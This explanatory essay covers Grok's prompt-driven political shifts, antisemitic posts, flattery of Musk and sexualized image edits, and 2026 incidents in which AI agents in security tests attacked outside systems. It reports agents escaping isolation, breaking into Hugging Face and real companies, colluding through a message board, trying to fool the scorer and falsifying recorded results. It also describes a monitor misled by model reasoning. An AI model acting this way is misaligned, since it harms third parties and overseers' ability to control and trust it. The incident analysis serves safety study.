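According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, xAI's first update after the MechaHitler posts moved Grok's answers significantly to the left, and a later update reversed this within days. Grok's answer on the number of genders changed from potentially infinite on 8 July to only two by 11 July.

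This is good evidence that short edits to the prompt can change Grok's politics, since the reporters used the same questions and varied the instructions. The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial prompt, and that version's answers were much more neutral, like those of ChatGPT and Gemini. That supports xAI's view that the instructions mattered more than the model. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a separate test with 2,500 political statements, found Grok 4 to the right of most models but still left of center.

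But a model's average answer to survey questions is weak evidence of how it behaves in a hostile thread. A model that gives moderate answers about taxes may still produce antisemitic memes when a prompt tells it to match the thread's tone. The published prompts that the Times used also didn't include the revived line about offending people.

Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes a case that helps show who was directing changes to Grok. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his favorite subjects. His public complaint and promise, followed by the changed answer, are evidence that Musk was involved. Nobody has produced comparable evidence of his involvement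 in the May edit about South Africa.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner

Within days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it consulted Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, and 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). When AFP asked whether humanity should colonize Mars, Grok 4 first looked at Musk's latest posts on the subject.

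Willison paid for a subscription and reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. When he asked Grok which side it supported and requested a one-word answer, it searched X for Musk's posts and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok compared both sides' arguments at length and didn't search for Musk's views.

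The system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk's views. Willison guessed that Grok 4 consulted them when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought this behavior was probably unintended. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, and Willison's test with the word "one" supports it.

On 13 July, xAI wrote in a comment added to the prompt that this was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). One day after saying that the model behind the Hitler posts was not at fault, xAI acknowledged a fault in its next model. The two faults are different, but the comment shows that xAI regarded changing the prompt as a temporary fix for some problems.

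When users asked for Grok 4's surname, the model searched the web because it didn't have one, found the viral posts about the earlier failure and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and, as Willison recorded, later appended the words "even when asked", apparently because the first wording had not been enough.

### Why the repairs kept coming

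Between 6 and 15 July, xAI added the "politically incorrect" line, removed it, restored it in Grok 4 and wrote new rules about independence and identity. It made each edit in response to something that users or Musk had noticed in public. The company seems to have relied on the public to find faults that it could have found earlier by testing.

Editing the prompt can be both the quickest fix and the correct one, but prompt edits often interact. An instruction to distrust the media leaves the model with fewer sources to rely on, so it may give more weight to posts on X. After the apology, according to The Decoder, xAI told Grok to assume bias on X as well, and to trust its own "knowledge and values". The instruction to trust its own knowledge is odd, because Musk said that knowledge contained too much garbage.

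Repeated failures don't prove that xAI is more careless than other developers. Grok answers strangers on a public network where many people enjoy provoking it, and journalists watch it closely because Musk owns it. A rival chatbot in the same position would also give embarrassing answers that people would share. The failures also differ from one another, so they probably don't all have the same root cause.

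Some faults kept returning in new forms. In February, someone at xAI told Grok to ignore sources that criticized Musk, and in July Grok 4 looked up his opinions without anyone telling it to. Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll in May and recommended Hitler in July. Inadequate testing before release is the best-supported contributing cause, since simple questions from the public quickly exposed most of these faults. There is strong evidence that xAI's leadership directed Grok's general move to the right, because Musk openly demanded it, but much weaker evidence that it directed the antisemitism. Nobody has shown that Musk wanted the antisemitism, and the repairs suggest that xAI didn't. Training probably contributed, as Musk wrote, but outsiders can't tell how much without access to the data.

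The Senate letter asked whether the tests before the May and July updates had suggested that Grok might become antisemitic and, if so, why xAI had released the updates anyway. xAI had not answered that question in its account of 12 July.

### Flattery in November and images in January

In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly, telling people on X, for example, that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", which means wording a request to trick a model into a bad answer. Some users were certainly trying to get the most ridiculous compliment they could, which can explain the most extreme answers. But asking which of two men is fitter isn't a trick, and a model that favors its owner in its answer was already faulty. xAI had dealt with a related problem in July by instructing Grok 4 to analyze questions independently of Musk's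 stated beliefs.

A more harmful failure followed around the turn of the year. People tagged Grok under photographs of women, and in some cases children, and asked it to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. Grok made the images and posted them publicly. Musk warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X then limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, and in mid-January said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

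The people who asked for these images were responsible for their requests, but the requests were short and plain, and the system carried them out. X's eventual restriction also showed that the company could block such edits. This failure required only an image tool that accepted the requests. Unlike the Hitler posts, it did not depend on revived code or an edit to the prompt.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission both opened formal investigations into X in January 2026. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law. The Commission set out to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them to the network. The American legislators had asked a similar question about testing six months earlier.

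## AI agents in 2026 and the misconfigured tests

When Grok praised Hitler, the harm was in the words it posted. An agent can also use tools to run programs, open websites and log in to accounts, often for hours without a person approving each step. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google attacked the computer systems of outside organizations during security tests, and the most common explanation was that somebody had set up the tests wrongly.

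When an agent misbehaves on a system it was not supposed to reach, its developer has to explain both how it got access and why it acted as it did once there. A configuration error can fully explain the access while explaining very little of the agent's behavior.

Agents leave better evidence than chatbots. The developer usually has a transcript of the agent's actions and its written reasoning, the text the model generates before each step. Microsoft's critics had little more than cropped screenshots of Tay. But the written reasoning may not show why the model acted as it did, and Anthropic at first relied on it too much.

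### What the developers disclosed

The tests measure how well a model can hack. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking to see the model's full ability. The main protection for everyone else is then the test's isolation from the internet.

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July. Its agents had bypassed the controls that separated them from the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI attributed the agents' behavior to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their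 goal.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The Israeli company Irregular had built the tests. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model, and an alignment failure is a model's failure to behave as its developer intends.

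Other developers had also used Irregular. In early August OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which a misconfiguration let its models reach the internet, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Meta said it had learned of its own incident from Irregular and was still investigating. Google disclosed its own incident in September. Its models had stopped once they recognized they were breaking into a real website, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*.

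At a conference in London on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg. He said the cause was the configuration, not models subverting safeguards. This agrees with what Anthropic found about the access. The admission is embarrassing for a company that sells secure tests, though perhaps less so than if models had defeated a test that its staff had set up properly.

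Irregular has published few details that outsiders can check. Its postmortem of 14 August didn't say how many tests had ended in attacks on real systems, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, called it heavy on "marketing spin", according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Lahav said in London that the company had solved the problem on the day it happened. He must have meant the day Irregular learned of it, because Anthropic notified the company on 27 July and has since found an incident from January.

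### An open door and what came through it

Suppose a college trains locksmiths on a street of mock houses, and a driver drops a trainee on a real street by mistake. The mistake explains why the trainee is at a stranger's door. It explains much less well why he would pick the lock, find a family's letters on the mat and still go on into the study, even if the college had told him that every house was a prop.

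The same kind of setup mistake gave all three of Anthropic's models an open internet connection, but they behaved differently. According to Anthropic's first account, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing everything was a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. These were different exercises, so the comparison is loose.

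Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given it internet access. So the conduct doesn't require an accidental connection. But this case involves only one model, and it too was running without its usual safeguards.

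A blocked task may have done more than the open connection to trigger some of these attacks. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its practice target before it turned to the real company, and the research model looked elsewhere when it couldn't reach its own target. The connection contributed, but it had been open all along, and the agents turned to other targets when they ran out of permitted ways to finish.

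### Anthropic's second diagnosis

In early August, Forkast argued that the behavior Anthropic had described was more complicated than an operational failure. In September, after further study, Anthropic largely agreed. It still called the configuration error the "proximate cause", but said the error had exposed misaligned behavior that its pre-release testing had missed.

Anthropic described two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had made stronger claims about Claude's beliefs than Claude's own statements could support.

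Mythos 5 was the worst case. Early on, it wrote that publishing its malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". To register an account with a public software library, it tried to find money to pay for a phone number, which would be an unusual need in a practice exercise. It then published the package there, and 15 outside systems installed it.

To test whether Mythos 5 had been unable to tell that the internet was real, Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79 percent of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion only about 1 percent of the time.

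The researchers then edited the transcript at various points and let the model continue from there.

| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the target was real | Said it might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but went ahead about as often as before |
| A flat statement that the machine was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
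| A reminder of the task's limits just before it acted | Stopped 90 percent of the time |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped 40 percent of the time |

The model's false belief explains part of the failure, since a flat statement changed what the model did. Anthropic's prompt had helped create that belief by telling the model that it had no internet access. But strong hints changed only what the model said, and if the belief were the whole explanation, weakening it should have changed the model's conduct too. The drop from 90 to 40 percent suggests that the model's recent actions also led it to continue.

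In July, Anthropic noted with "cautious optimism" that its most recent model, a research model, had stopped by itself. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5 percent of the time, so the outcome may have been luck.

To compare models fairly, Anthropic built an imitation of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12 percent. With roughly the same setup, behavior depended heavily on the model. The percentages themselves are less informative than the differences between models, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and the models could correctly conclude that they were in a simulation.

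Anthropic didn't find a single root cause in the training, but it now says that removing one set of exercises was a mistake that probably helped to make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. The exercises rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic trained one version with them and one without, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Alignment tests showed a small decline in that version, within the range Anthropic had seen before, and the company chose it. OpenAI made a similar choice in April 2025, when it released the flattering version of ChatGPT that users seemed to prefer.

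The July diagnosis was convenient for Anthropic, which contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's in the same post. But the company published the diagnosis within a week of finding the incidents, and included the details that critics used against it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew the diagnosis was too favorable, and the company corrected it about six weeks later.

### Whether proper isolation would have been enough

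Developers can reasonably reply that they had switched off the safeguards on purpose, and that a sealed test would have kept the agents away from anyone's systems, whatever the models were inclined to do. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI reported that in preliminary experiments, its production instructions and software cut the tendency to attack forbidden systems to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. Experts who spoke to CNBC thought the coverage was too dramatic, since the testers had told the models to look for weaknesses, but they added that monitoring could have caught the open connection in time.

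This reply matters more than the argument about causes to someone deciding whether to use a released product, but it doesn't settle that argument. Microsoft's five-turn limit could prevent outbursts from Bing Chat without showing what caused them, and a sealed environment can likewise contain a reckless agent without making it less reckless.

The safeguards also depend partly on the model's conduct. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterward, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when researchers removed the reasoning. The repeated statements in the reasoning that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too.

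The reply is weakest for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had isolated that test and its agents found a way around the isolation. Better controls might have stopped them, but nobody had left the connection open, so Lahav's explanation of the Irregular tests doesn't apply to this case.

### OpenAI and METR on the agents' motive

OpenAI asked two organizations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to carry out a separate investigation, which they published on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The two reports agree on much of what happened but differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

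OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and described their attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact on an improvised message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answer for any task. But they expected the scorer to reject it because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

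METR understood that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could apparently have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

METR's evidence about motive is better because METR traced it through the messages and written reasoning of individual agents. The two accounts differ partly in emphasis, since OpenAI also described attempts to deceive the scorer, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, lists finding solutions among the agents' lesser reasons. But the difference affects the fix. If agents want the answers, a developer can hide them better, but that wouldn't have stopped agents that already had the answers and wanted to look honest.

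The two reports also seem to disagree about tampering. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined, in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of a command. The falsifications METR noticed were small and obvious trials. OpenAI's graders may use a different record, but METR guessed that a grader checking for cheating would have used transcripts like the ones METR had.

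Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents. According to METR's summary, the prompt made clear that an agent should use only one specified weakness in its target and said that the agent would fail if it used another method. Anthropic had suggested in July that clearly stating what was out of bounds would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But OpenAI's agents had limits of that kind and discussed them at length while looking for ways around them.

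### How OpenAI's training contributed

OpenAI's explanation of the conduct went well beyond a misconfigured test. The company searched its training records and found cases in which a model had been rewarded for cheating or for breaking into part of its surroundings. This sort of probing became more common over one training run that contributed to the main model. Agents had also learned in training to pass each other messages through channels not intended for that purpose.

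The test then gave them a reason to use these habits. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. The ratio of the two rates is

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) = 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents with more room to reason also took part more often. Both patterns fit OpenAI's explanation, although neither shows that the rewards caused the attack.

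Anthropic ran something closer to an experiment, testing eight of its production models in a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack. None of them attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring attacked in 38 percent of runs. This is another company's model in a simulation, and Anthropic kept the attack easy so that it would test willingness rather than skill. Still, the result is the best available evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to this kind of conduct.

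OpenAI's own timeline makes its phrase "unexpected confluence" hard to accept. Agents were already leaving each other notes in May, and late that month an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a similar test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over part of its own research systems. It shut down the affected service, made repairs and resumed security tests on 7 July, and the new break-in began the next day.

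OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. It admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on this admission. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these dates, since outsiders could hardly have discovered them. But by July, its staff had separately seen most of what it later called unexpected.

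OpenAI also did not notice the attack while it was happening. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

METR describes the limits of its investigation in unusual detail. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own systems. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behavior had arisen in training, the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

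The investigators could not question the model responsible for about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. This also meant they couldn't run the kind of replay that changed Anthropic's mind about Mythos 5. They had too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to analyze it. METR caught these analysis agents making errors and worried that they described the attackers too charitably.

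OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from any removals disclosed in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admitted that while drafting and negotiating the text it had kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but said it stood by its findings.

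These limits don't make METR's account of the motive less credible, since it was less flattering to the agents than OpenAI's and rests on about 1,300 transcripts. They matter more for the explanation of the training, because OpenAI is the only source on which habits it had rewarded and how they grew. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR has asked companies to track such incidents systematically and, in serious cases, to let outside experts run the models involved and analyze the training data.

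Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and permission to speak to employees about confidential matters. The company also said in September that it would start reporting regularly on its models' misbehavior, with clear criteria for what it discloses and when.

Such reports can include only what a company has looked for and found. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search, and staff discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.
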